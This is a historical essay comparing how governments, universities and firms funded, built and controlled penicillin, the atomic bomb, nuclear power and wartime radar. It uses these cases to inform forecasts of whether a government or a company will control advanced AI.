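# Where transformative technologies came from: governments, universities, large firms and small companies, and what their history suggests about advanced AI

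## What it means to ask where a technology came from

Far-reaching technologies have come out of very different organisations. The US Army ran the programme that built the atomic bomb. Physicists at British government research stations and American universities developed radar, and the US Defense Department paid for the computer network that grew into the internet. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, invented the transistor. Two brothers who ran a bicycle shop in Ohio invented the aeroplane and paid for the work themselves. Economists and historians have long compared such cases to find out which kinds of institutions and sources of money new technology depends on.

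People who work on AI policy now ask the same question about the future. Private companies build the leading AI systems today, but it is uncertain whether a company or a government will be first to build advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work of human experts, including AI research. Whoever runs such a project can direct it, halt it, see the results of its safety tests and collect the profits, while everyone else has to rely on law, contract or persuasion. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 forecasting study by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, notes that risks can arise both while developers are building a system and after they put it to use, so influence over both periods matters. Companies and states also have different motives. Technology firms sell to a world market and serve national interests only as a secondary aim, while states pursue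 AI for economic and military power (Leung 2019, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*). A decent forecast of who will control advanced AI would let people prepare, which is why *Will the US government control the first AGI?* looks at who controlled past innovations.

### General-purpose, strategic and dual-use technologies

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" in a paper circulated in 1992 and published in 1995. They defined such a technology by three features: many sectors use it, it keeps improving, and its improvement makes invention in those sectors more productive. Their economic argument depends mostly on the third feature. Better chips, for example, make it worth designing new devices, which enlarge the market for chips and give chipmakers a reason to improve them again. But because part of the benefit of each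 side's effort goes to the other, both may invest too little and too late.

In their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*, Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar defined a general-purpose technology as one that starts with much room for improvement and comes to be widely used, for many purposes, with effects across the economy. They identified about two dozen such technologies in all of history, from the domestication of plants to the internet. Later studies of AI have borrowed their definition.

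The boundary of the class is blurry. In a review of *Economic Transformations*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006) complained that the book's list includes ships, which only move things, but not the screw, which goes into almost every machine. Another historian, Alexander Field, gave the felt-tipped pen as an example of a tool with many uses but little importance. The three economists, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, responded with a longer list of tests in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. A general-purpose technology must also have no close substitutes, which excludes the pen, and it must enable further inventions that would be impossible or uneconomic without it. They accept that the boundary is a matter of degree and that a technology can cross it gradually. The electronic computer clearly became general-purpose between 1950 and 1990, but nobody can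 name the year it did.

The internet meets all of these definitions. Bekar and his colleagues include it, as does the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018), a short entry in the US government's survey of science and engineering. Bekar and his colleagues note that the internet's builders had particular uses in mind and did not foresee how general it would become.

Nuclear power is the disputed example of a general-purpose technology. In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), a lecture based on his book of the same name, the economist Vernon Ruttan counts it among six general-purpose technologies that owe much to defence money. Brauer (2007), in a review article with the same title, found the choice puzzling because in 2004 reactors supplied only 20 percent of US electricity and 8 percent of the country's energy. Brauer's view is more convincing. Electricity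 from a reactor is no different to use than electricity from a coal plant, so nuclear power has close substitutes in most of its uses. The general-purpose technology is electricity, and a reactor is one way to make it. Leung's ratings support this view, placing nuclear technology high on economic value and security relevance but low on generality.

Radar does not qualify either, although it is harder to find anyone who has argued this. It is missing from the 2005 list and from Ruttan's six, and Ruttan mentions it only as the source of a minor spin-off, the microwave oven. Radar has one use, locating objects by bouncing radio waves off them. Air forces, airports, ships and weather forecasters badly need that, but most of the economy has no direct use for it.

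Radar and nuclear energy are better described as strategic and dual-use. A technology is *strategic* if states regard it as important to their military or economic power, and *dual-use* if it has both civilian and military applications (some writers use "dual-use" more broadly, for anything that can do both good and harm). The internet is strategic, dual-use and general-purpose, and Leung classifies AI the same way. As precedents, the bomb and wartime radar can show how states behave when a technology affects their security, but they are much less informative about a technology that thousands of firms can also sell.

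### Who pays, who does the work and who decides

Four kinds of organisation recur in these histories: government laboratories, universities, large firms and small companies. A *government laboratory* belongs to the state or has mainly officials in charge, even if a contractor operates it day to day. The Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California counts as one because the Department of Energy owns it, although a private partner runs it. No sharp line separates large firms from small companies, but a large firm can pay for research out of the profits on its existing products, while a small company needs investors, a patron or an early customer.

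Naming one organisation may not fully answer where a technology came from, because three different bodies can fill three roles. The *funder* pays for the work, the *performer* does it, and the *controller* decides whether it continues and how the result is used. Ruttan gives several examples in which the funder and the performer were different. The US Army paid for ENIAC, an early electronic computer, and engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built it. By 1953 the Army Signal Corps was paying for about half of the transistor development at Bell Laboratories, a private company's laboratory. A writer can therefore truthfully call the transistor of the 1950s a corporate achievement, referring to the performer, or a military one, referring to the funder. A *contract laboratory* is a university or company laboratory that does work the state has ordered and paid for.

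Control is the hardest of the roles to define, and writers on AI define it differently. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* calls a project *government-led* only if the government both decides when development starts and stops and acquires the finished system. Suppose the White House received daily reports on a company's training run and had the power to stop it, but let the company finish and release the system unhindered. The project would not be government-led, because the government acquired nothing. A project would also fall short if the law required companies to hand over a copy of any militarily important system but officials had no say in its development. *Will the US government control the first AGI?* uses a looser definition, under which the government is in control if it can make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. A project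 could meet this definition without being government-led if officials made most of those decisions but left the finished system with the company.

### Four stages, and the case of penicillin

The answer also depends on the stage of development. Most technologies pass through four: someone discovers the principle, someone makes a first working device, someone learns to produce it at scale, and finally it comes into wide use. Bekar and colleagues similarly distinguish a principle from a technology. The Greek idea of mechanical advantage is a principle, while knowing how to make a lever that exploits it is a technology. They also warn against attributing a whole technology to one invention. Electricity as a commercial good needed the dynamo, the alternator, the transformer and the transmission line, and none of these was the single critical step.

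Penicillin is not a general-purpose technology, but its history is short and well recorded, and the work changed hands at almost every stage.

The principle behind penicillin came from a London hospital. In September 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's, noticed that a mould had killed the bacteria around it on a culture plate, and he published the finding in 1929. His department supported itself largely by selling vaccines, which the drug company Parke-Davis marketed, so even this academic discovery depended partly on commercial income. Fleming's assistants tried to purify the active substance but could not keep it stable, and he did not pursue it as a drug for patients.

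The first working version of penicillin, which for a drug means a preparation that cures an infection in a living body, came from the University of Oxford. Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and Norman Heatley began working on it there in 1939. Britain's Medical Research Council, a government body, gave a few hundred pounds a year, and the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, gave $5,000 a year for five years. In May 1940 the team infected eight mice with a lethal dose of streptococci and treated four of them. By the next morning the four untreated mice were dead and the treated ones were alive. The first patient, an Oxford policeman named Albert Alexander, began to recover in February 1941, but the team could not make enough of the drug to continue treating him, and he died the following month.

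British drug firms were busy with the war, so in July 1941 Florey and Heatley took their penicillin mould to the United States. A Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, which looked for uses for surplus crops, agreed to help at public expense. Its microbiologist Andrew Moyer fed the mould on corn steep liquor, a waste product of starch-making, and raised the penicillin yield roughly tenfold. The laboratory also worked on growing the mould throughout a deep tank instead of on the surface of shallow pans. Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and other companies then had to make the process work in a factory. Pfizer, which knew fermentation from making citric acid, opened a large deep-tank plant in Brooklyn in March 1944. The companies spent more than $20 million of their own money on penicillin plants, helped by generous tax write-offs, and the federal government spent nearly $8 million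 on others. American output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 6.8 trillion in 1945.

The armed forces were the first to use penicillin widely, and they took most of the early supply. Government purchasing, or *procurement*, can give a new technology its first market in this way. Federal agencies rationed the remaining civilian supply until March 1945, when American pharmacies could begin selling the drug freely.

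A hospital, a university, a government laboratory and a group of companies can each correctly claim one stage of penicillin's development. Even the wartime production effort alone is hard to classify. The state bought most of the output and decided who received the rest, which looks like control, but the companies ran their own plants and kept the business afterwards. Nationality also makes cases harder to count. The 2025 forecasting study, whose dataset covers only American innovations, leaves out antibiotics.

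### Why economists expect different origins

There is a standard economic reason to expect different organisations at different stages. Richard Nelson set it out in 1959, in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research", and Kenneth Arrow generalised it in 1962. A firm pays for research only if it expects its share of the value to exceed the cost, and much of the value of new knowledge goes to other people. Suppose a project costs 20 and is worth 100 to society, but the firm can capture only a tenth of that value. The firm would spend 20 to earn 10, so it declines, and society forgoes a net gain of 80.

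Nelson thought the problem was worst in basic research, where nobody can predict which industry will benefit. A large firm with many product lines is more likely than a small one to have a use for an unexpected result. Arrow added that research is risky, and that investors cannot insure themselves against failure without weakening the researchers' incentive to succeed. He also argued that knowledge is hard to sell, because a buyer cannot judge its value before seeing it and has no need to pay for it afterward.

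GPS shows how much of a technology's benefit can go to people other than its builder. The US government built the satellite navigation system and lets anyone use it for free. Nextgov's *Funding the future* (2026) cites an estimate, from a study for a federal standards agency, that GPS had generated $1.4 trillion in economic benefits for American business. A private owner could have charged for the signal, but fewer people would have used it and the total benefit would have been smaller.

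If Nelson and Arrow are right, public and charitable money should matter most at the stage of principle, when the result is an idea anyone can read about, and private money should take over as the result becomes a product or a plant that someone can own. Penicillin fits this only in part. Chain wanted to patent the Oxford work, but senior figures in British science told him it would be unethical, and Oxford earned next to nothing from the drug. But government money returned at the production stage, where Nelson and Arrow would lead us to expect less of it, partly because of the war and partly because companies feared that chemists would soon synthesise penicillin and make their fermentation tanks worthless.

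The argument is about who funds the work. It leaves open who should do the work or control it, since a government can pay a company as easily as it can build a laboratory. Ruttan (2008) draws a related conclusion from the theory of general-purpose technologies, that sustained growth requires public investment in developing them, and finds the American record broadly consistent with it. Brauer objects that such a record shows only who did pay, since researchers funded by the military might have found other sponsors, and a civilian agency could have backed computer networks just as well. Answering him requires evidence of what happened when public or charitable funders stayed away. Penicillin provides a little of this evidence. Fleming's paper was available to every drug company in the world for ten years before the Oxford team began, and none of them turned penicillin into a medicine.

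## A government-run programme: the atomic bomb and nuclear power

The American government paid for parts of penicillin's development but left most of the business to private firms. It took much more control of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. From 1942 the US Army directed the work, and the government owned the main plants and took everything they produced. The project became the standard example for people who want a state to build a difficult technology quickly. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

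### Fission and the British calculation

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. They worked at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Chemistry, which industry and the state funded together. Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two and released a great deal of energy. Frisch named the process fission. Physicists soon learned that each split also frees about two neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If on average more than one of them does so, the reaction grows by itself. All of this had been published in physics journals by the end of 1939.

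Getting from there to a bomb was harder. Only about one part in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235, the light isotope that splits easily. A pile of natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction if a material such as graphite slows the neutrons, but in a bomb a reaction that slow would blow the metal apart before releasing much energy. A bomb therefore needs fast neutrons and nearly pure uranium-235, and nobody had separated more than a trace of it.

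Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee at the University of Birmingham, had published a formula in 1939 for the critical mass, the smallest lump that can sustain a chain reaction without too many neutrons escaping. He put no numbers into it because the measurements were too rough, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. Around February 1940 Frisch, who had also come to Birmingham, asked him what would happen in a large piece of pure uranium-235.

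Frisch and Peierls (1940) calculated that about a pound of uranium-235 would be enough for an atomic bomb. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, they told the British government that such a bomb could equal 1,000 tons of dynamite and destroy the centre of a big city. They thought Germany might already be building one. Since no shelter would help, they argued that the best defence was the threat to reply in kind, and that Britain should start at once even if it never meant to attack with the weapon.

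Frisch and Peierls's estimate of one pound was roughly a hundred times too low, since the critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 is around 50 kilograms. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) reworks the calculation and still judges their analysis fundamentally sound. The mistake probably helped their case, because a correct estimate would have made the project look much less practical in 1940.

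The British government set up a group of scientists, code-named the MAUD Committee, to look into it. The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that its members had started "with more skepticism than belief" but had become convinced. They reported in July 1941 that 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. They estimated that a plant costing about £5 million (then about $20 million) could make enough for three bombs a month, and the chemical company ICI thought the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. These forecasts were far too optimistic. The American plant that used the committee's preferred method eventually cost over $500 million. Britain could not spare the resources for a full programme during the war, so the report had its main effect in Washington.

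### The slow American start

The Americans had formally begun first. President Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee in October 1939, after Albert Einstein wrote to warn him about German research. The government's first outlay, in February 1940, was $6,000. Gosling (2010) records in *The Manhattan Project*, the Department of Energy's official history, that university scientists did most of the American work of 1939 and 1940 with money from private foundations. From Nelson and Arrow's argument, one would expect charitable money at this stage. It paid for the research that established uranium-235 as the important isotope, but was not enough to build a factory.

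In May 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences advised Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research, that a bomb was possible but certainly not before 1945. The date turned out to be right, but the advice did not help Bush, who needed evidence that uranium would soon be useful if the country went to war.

Bush received a draft of the British report that July. OSTI's *The MAUD Report*, a short history from the Department of Energy's technical information office, attributes the British report's influence to its specific plan and to Bush and Roosevelt's trust in the scientists behind it. Bush saw the president in October and asked the Academy to look again. This time the National Academy of Sciences (1941) reported that fission bombs might within a few years become the predominant factor in military action. Its committee estimated the critical mass at between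 2 and 100 kilograms, a wide range that included the correct value. Roosevelt gave his approval in January 1942, six weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Scientists had run the programme but had no experience of building factories, so in June 1942 Roosevelt gave the construction to the Army Corps of Engineers. The first officer in charge, Colonel James Marshall, delayed buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted immediately. In September the Army put Leslie Groves, who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge of the whole project, and within two days he had moved to acquire the site. Groves took over almost four years after Hahn and Strassmann's experiment, and his organisation produced a usable bomb in just under three more years.

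### How the Manhattan Project worked

In May 1942 the scientific leaders compared four ways of making bomb material, could not tell which would succeed, and recommended pursuing all of them. Three were ways to separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. The fourth was to make plutonium, a new element that also splits easily, by leaving uranium in a working reactor and then extracting the plutonium chemically. Groves dropped one of the separation methods, the centrifuge, that November because vibration kept destroying the test machines. He moved the other three methods to full scale, largely skipping the pilot plants that normally come between laboratory and factory.

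| Site | What happened there | Main contractors | Cost to the end of 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-25, Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Uranium gas passed through porous barriers, which let the lighter isotope through slightly faster | Kellex, Union Carbide | $512 million |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Magnets bent beams of uranium atoms, the lighter ones more sharply | Stone & Webster, Tennessee Eastman | $478 million |
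| S-50, Oak Ridge | Uranium compound circulated between hot and cold pipe walls, and the lighter isotope collected near the hot one | H. K. Ferguson | $16 million |
| Hanford, Washington | Reactors made plutonium, and chemical plants extracted it | DuPont | $390 million |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Scientists designed and assembled the bombs | University of California | $74 million |

The costs in the table come from *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013).

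None of the separation plants worked as its designers had hoped. At Y-12 the first set of magnets short-circuited in late 1943 because rust and sediment had got into the cooling oil, a fault that a pilot plant might have exposed. For a long time nobody could make a good enough barrier for K-25. By early 1945 the engineers were feeding partly enriched uranium from S-50 and K-25 into Y-12 for the final step. The project had funded several methods in case some failed, and it needed three of them together to make enough enriched uranium for one bomb.

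Having two materials gave similar protection at the design stage. Los Alamos first planned to fire one piece of uranium or plutonium into another inside a gun barrel. In July 1944 its scientists gave up the plutonium gun because reactor-made plutonium contained an isotope that fissions spontaneously, which would have set off the reaction before the two pieces met. The gun still worked for uranium, but for plutonium the laboratory reorganised around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of metal from all sides at once. The scientists were sure enough of the uranium gun to send it into combat untested, at Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. They tested implosion in the New Mexico desert on 16 July, and the Army Air Forces used it at Nagasaki on 9 August.

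Groves's Army staff bought land, let contracts and set deadlines, while private companies built and ran the plants. The best example is DuPont, whose managers were reluctant to take the job because critics had accused the company of profiteering in the First World War. They agreed to work for their costs plus one dollar, to hand over all patents and to leave the bomb business after the war. DuPont's engineers also insisted on giving the Hanford reactor many more fuel channels than the physicists thought it needed, and some physicists complained about the company's caution. When the reactor started up in September 1944, it ran for a few hours and then lost power because xenon-135, a by-product of fission, was absorbing the neutrons. Those physicists had not foreseen the problem, but loading fuel into the spare channels kept the reactor running.

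At Los Alamos, by contrast, the University of California held the contract and supplied the staff, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the science, and the Army guarded the site. Groves had wanted the scientists in uniform. Several scientists Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected that scientific questions should not be settled by a chain of command, and the laboratory stayed civilian.

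The Manhattan Project counts as government-led even under the strict 2025 definition, although companies and universities did most of the work.

### What it cost

At its peak the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people. By the end of the war it had spent $2.2 billion, about fifteen times the original estimate of $148 million reported in the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). In its most expensive year it took 1 percent of federal spending and 0.4 percent of GDP. Its total cost was about 0.3 percent of American output for 1943 to 1945, which was about $655 billion. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the cost at $20 billion in 1996 prices, or 0.6 percent of the roughly $3.3 trillion spent on the whole American war effort.

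Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on production at scale. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the uranium and plutonium, took 84 percent of it, while Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, took only 4 percent. No private body had a reason to pay for the plants, because they might have failed and the only possible customer was the government.

### Secrecy and the Soviet spies

Groves allowed people to know only what their jobs required. Many workers learned what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. Congress knew almost nothing either. The Secretary of War discouraged members who asked questions, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls a "blank check". Harry Truman had to be briefed on the project after he became president. Gosling considers the secrecy a hidden advantage,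 because Groves could make huge and risky decisions without the usual political argument. That is probably true, but the secrecy also left Congress with almost no control over one of the largest weapons programmes in the country's history.

Keeping groups apart also slowed the technical work. Roosevelt had excluded the Navy from the bomb project, and Groves did not keep up with the Navy's own uranium research. In April 1944 Oppenheimer told him in a letter that a Navy scientist, Philip Abelson, was building a small plant that separated isotopes by heat. Groves had a copy about twenty times larger, called S-50, built at Oak Ridge. Secrecy was only part of the reason for the delay, because Bush had known of Abelson's work since 1942 and had thought it too slow to matter.

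None of this kept the project secret from the Soviet Union. British discussion of the MAUD report probably first alerted Soviet intelligence, according to OSTI. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, passed information to Moscow throughout his time there. Oppenheimer had insisted that scientists inside the laboratory be able to talk freely. This sped up the work, but it also let Fuchs, who was in the theory group, see much of the bomb's design. When Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that America had a powerful new weapon, Stalin already knew about the project.

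*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) recounts that some American policymakers expected to keep a monopoly on the bomb for the foreseeable future. But in September 1944, Bush and his deputy James Conant predicted that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, using a plutonium design close to the American one. Spying saved Soviet scientists time, but they still had to build the factories. Bush and Conant had made their forecast without knowing about Fuchs.

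### Why Germany built no bomb

Germany had several of the same advantages. Fission was a German discovery, and German chemical companies were among the best in the world. The German army began to fund uranium research in September 1939, before Roosevelt's committee first met, and by 1940 it had taken over much of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics. Nevertheless, German scientists were little closer to a weapon in 1945 than at the start of the war.

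The German scientists made some technical mistakes. After testing impure graphite, they wrongly concluded that graphite would not work in a reactor, so they relied on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which Allied saboteurs and bombers repeatedly attacked. The more important difference from the American programme was a decision about scale. In early 1942 the German army's weapons office concluded that uranium would not affect the outcome of the war and gave up control of the research. In June the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister. Speer wrote in his memoirs that the scientists asked for so little money that he concluded a bomb was years away. That same month Roosevelt gave the construction job to the US Army. The Germans continued small reactor experiments at several competing institutes. Their last, in a cave at Haigerloch in early 1945, fell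 short of the self-sustaining chain reaction that Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago had achieved in December 1942.

Historians still argue about whether Heisenberg wanted to give Hitler a bomb, but even if he was fully committed, he would have needed an industrial complex like Oak Ridge, and no German official ever ordered one built. Germany probably could not have built one under Allied bombing. The United States had spare industrial capacity and an ocean on either side. It also had many of the physicists whom Hitler and Mussolini had driven out, including Fermi, Hans Bethe and Leo Szilard.

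The Congressional Research Service points to a clear threat, a single goal and a government customer as reasons for the American programme's success. It contrasts the bomb with federal energy research after the 1973 oil crisis, which cost $118 billion over 35 years, against $22 billion for the Manhattan Project at the same prices, and is generally seen as less successful. Energy research had to serve several goals at once, and its results had to sell to private buyers. The bomb also suited a state programme because physicists already understood the principle, so more money and engineers could speed up development, and because the work could be divided into plants that different contractors built at the same time.

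But Germany also had a known principle, a military customer and a war. It did not have the fear of a rival bomb. British and American scientists assumed they were behind, and they repeatedly used that argument with their governments. German scientists generally believed they were ahead, and the news of Hiroshima astonished them.

The fear was mistaken, and the Americans acted on it late. Germany, the enemy that had prompted them to build the bomb, surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first test. The bomb might have been ready in time if they had decided in 1940 to build factories, but nobody had discovered plutonium by then or could say how much uranium a bomb needed.

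### From submarines to power stations

After the war Congress had to decide who would control the technology. An early bill would have kept a strong role for the military, and scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge lobbied against it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge but kept the state monopoly. The government owned all bomb-grade material and the plants that made it, and no private company could own a reactor. Firms could work on nuclear energy only as the commission's contractors.

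The Navy was the most determined customer for a reactor. A submarine of the 1940s had to surface often to run its diesel engines and recharge its batteries. A nuclear submarine would need no air for its engine and could stay down for weeks. Captain Hyman Rickover led the effort and held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, so he could approve his own requests. He gave the main contract to Westinghouse and chose a reactor in which ordinary water under high pressure slows the neutrons and carries away the heat. This design was compact, and naval engineers had long experience with water and steam. The submarine *Nautilus* put to sea with a reactor of this type in January 1955. Rickover also had General Electric develop a reactor cooled by liquid sodium for a second submarine, the *Seawolf*. Its steam system leaked, and the Navy replaced the reactor with a water-cooled one.

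Ordinary water absorbs so many neutrons that a reactor using it cannot run on natural uranium and needs fuel with extra uranium-235. This was a small problem for the United States, because the bomb programme had left it with huge enrichment plants. Britain and Canada wanted reactors that could use natural uranium, so Britain chose graphite and gas, and Canada chose heavy water.

The first full-scale American power station came out of the naval programme. To save money, President Eisenhower's administration cancelled a reactor for an aircraft carrier in 1953, and the commission had Rickover's team turn the design into a civilian plant. Duquesne Light, a Pittsburgh electricity company, offered a site at Shippingport, paid for the turbines and put $5 million towards the reactor. The government paid for the rest of the reactor and owned it. Shippingport began supplying power in December 1957,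 and its electricity cost several times as much as electricity from coal.

By then Eisenhower had launched Atoms for Peace, a 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries, and Congress had passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private firms own and run reactors under licence. The government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years. Companies were still nervous, mainly because no insurer would cover a major accident, so in 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability at $560 million and promised that the government would pay most of it. The commission now both promoted and regulated the industry, a conflict that Congress ended only in 1974, when it moved regulation to a separate agency.

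In 1954 the commission tried to repeat the wartime method of backing several designs by adopting a plan to develop five kinds of power reactor. This time the contest was uneven from the start, because the Navy had already paid for years of work on pressurised water, and Westinghouse already had trained engineers, suppliers and a working product. General Electric moved to a related design in which the water boils inside the reactor. In 1963 it offered a New Jersey utility a complete plant at Oyster Creek for a fixed price that looked competitive with coal. Westinghouse made similar offers, and utilities ordered in large numbers. Both manufacturers lost heavily on the fixed-price plants, but by the time they stopped offering them, water-cooled reactors had become the standard choice. Pressurised-water reactors now make up more than two-thirds of the world's power reactors.

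The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that the dominance of water reactors was a case of lock-in, in which an early lead brings experience and lower costs until rivals cannot catch up, whether or not they were better to begin with. The history supports his account of how water reactors won, but it is much less clear that they beat a better design. Sodium-cooled reactors continued to have leaks and fires, and Britain's later gas-cooled stations ran years late and far over budget. The Navy had chosen water reactors for submarines, where space was scarce and cost mattered little, and electricity companies bought the resulting designs although their priorities were the opposite.

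## University laboratories on government contract: radar and the first computers

By the end of the Second World War the American armed forces had bought more than $3 billion worth of radar, well above the cost of the atomic bomb. The Army ran the bomb project itself, but the main American radar laboratory was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where civilian physicists worked on a government contract. The University of Pennsylvania built the ENIAC computer for the Army in a similar way. This arrangement was new. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that before 1940 the federal government paid for little outside research except in agriculture. Earlier attempts at large-scale funding had stalled because scientists wanted to choose their own work and taxpayers wanted to know what they were paying for.

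### Radar in the 1930s

A radar set measures distance by timing the echoes of short radio pulses. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so an echo that returns after a thousandth of a second came from an object 150 kilometres away. Heinrich Hertz showed in the 1880s that metal reflects radio waves, and in 1904 another German, Christian Hülsmeyer, patented a ship detector that nobody bought. Interest revived as bombers became faster. Several countries developed radar independently in the mid-1930s, according to Wikipedia's *Radar in World War II*.

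Military laboratories did much of the early work on radar. In 1930 Lawrence Hyland of the US Naval Research Laboratory found that aircraft using a nearby airfield were disturbing his radio signals. The laboratory had a working pulse radar by 1936, and the Army's Signal Corps ran a separate programme. Invention & Technology's *The Road To Radar* describes the early American effort as the part-time work of half a dozen scientists. In Germany the navy's signals researchers turned to GEMA, a small new company, which built the navy's first radar sets and an early-warning radar called Freya.

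British radar began early in 1935, when an Air Ministry official asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a government radio research station, whether a radio beam could disable an aircraft or its crew. His assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that it could not, but that an aircraft should reflect enough radio energy to reveal its position. That February they set up a receiver in a field near a BBC transmitter at Daventry and detected a bomber about eight miles away. The ministry then opened its own laboratory on the Suffolk coast, with Watson-Watt in charge. The laboratory designed the radar system, known as Chain Home, and private companies made the transmitters and receivers. By September 1939 about 20 stations covered the southern and eastern coasts.

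Chain Home was crude. It used waves around 12 metres long, its aerials hung from masts more than 100 metres high, and it could not follow aircraft inland. Some German sets were more precise. But the Royal Air Force had practised using Chain Home for several years. Operators telephoned their sightings to a filter room, where staff sorted out conflicting reports, and controllers then directed fighters to the bombers by radio. *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015) attributes much of the British success to direction and money from a committee under the scientist Henry Tizard, in contrast to Germany, where competing agencies communicated badly, and the United States, where nobody coordinated the separate programmes. Organisation was probably only part of the reason. Britain expected to be bombed, so its government had a more urgent use for early warning than the German and American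 governments did.

### The cavity magnetron and the Tizard Mission

Radar engineers in every country wanted shorter waves. An aerial must be several wavelengths across to form a narrow beam, so a radar set that uses 10-centimetre waves can have a dish small enough for the nose of an aircraft. It can also detect low-flying planes that longer-wave radar misses. But it was difficult to generate enough power at such short wavelengths. The most promising American source, a vacuum tube called the klystron, produced about one watt at 10 centimetres, according to Wikipedia's *MIT Radiation Laboratory*.

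John Randall and Harry Boot solved this problem at the University of Birmingham, where the Admiralty was paying the physics department to develop short-wave valves. Their cavity magnetron was a copper block with a large hole through the middle and six smaller holes around it, each joined to the large hole by a slot. A heated rod in the large hole gives off electrons. A high voltage pulls them outwards, and a magnet bends their paths so that they sweep past the slots. This makes electric currents oscillate around the small holes, much as blowing across the neck of a bottle makes the air inside vibrate. The size of the small holes sets the wavelength of the radio waves produced.

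The first magnetron ran on 21 February 1940 and produced about 400 watts at a wavelength of just under ten centimetres. Frisch and Peierls were working on their uranium calculation at the same university in the same weeks, partly because security rules barred them, as refugees, from radar work.

Randall and Boot's magnetron was a laboratory apparatus that needed a constantly running pump to maintain its vacuum. Eric Megaw's group at the General Electric Company (GEC), a British firm unrelated to the American General Electric, turned it into a sealed valve that an aircraft could carry. By the summer of 1940 its pulses reached about ten kilowatts. Engineers in Japan and the Soviet Union had already built similar magnetrons, and the Soviet group published its design in 1940. Neither country used the device on nearly the scale that Britain and the United States did, so the invention alone did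 not ensure wide use.

Britain was short of factories to make the magnetron. In August 1940 Tizard flew to North America to offer British military secrets in return for American help, and his team followed by ship with a magnetron. The most important person they met was Alfred Loomis, a Wall Street financier who had studied microwaves in a private laboratory on his estate. He now chaired the Microwave Committee of the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), the civilian body that Vannevar Bush had persuaded Roosevelt to create in June. Loomis was also a cousin of Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and Bonvillian's *The Connected Science Model for Innovation* describes how he used the connection to win quick approval. Over three weeks his committee and the British visitors planned an American radar programme, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Bell Laboratories tested the magnetron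 in October and was soon making copies.

### The Radiation Laboratory

Several American companies were interested in the radar work, but Discover's *This Tycoon's Secret Radar Lab Helped Win WWII* recounts that Loomis decided on a new organisation that could draw on industry, the armed forces and universities. MIT had a few scientists with microwave experience and could attract more, and its location near the sea and Boston's airport made testing easier. MIT's president, Karl Compton, was a member of the NDRC, but he worried about the effect on the campus and had to be persuaded to host the laboratory.

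About 20 scientists under the physicist Lee DuBridge began work on 10 November 1940, months before the contract was ready. They took the name Radiation Laboratory so that outsiders would think they were doing nuclear physics, which then seemed to have little military use. By January they were testing radar from the roofs of MIT buildings, and in February the Army asked them for experimental sets for its aircraft.

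The laboratory had 3,897 staff by August 1945, and its contracts came to $106.8 million, according to its Wikipedia article. That is about a fifth of what its parent agency spent on research and development. The staff worked on more than 100 radar systems. The SCR-584 tracked aircraft automatically and directed anti-aircraft guns, and H2X showed bomber crews the ground through cloud. Loran, a navigation system, let ships and aircraft work out their position from the timing of radio pulses sent by fixed stations. Ten-centimetre radar let Allied aircraft find surfaced submarines at night, and in early 1943 the warning receivers on German submarines could not detect it.

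Bonvillian argues in *Lessons from DARPA for Innovating in Defense Legacy Sectors* that the Americans copied British organisation as well as the magnetron, particularly the habit of putting scientists in direct contact with the equipment's users. The Radiation Laboratory posted staff to military bases and to the front, where they installed radar sets, trained operators, worked out tactics and learned which faults mattered.

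### How an OSRD contract worked

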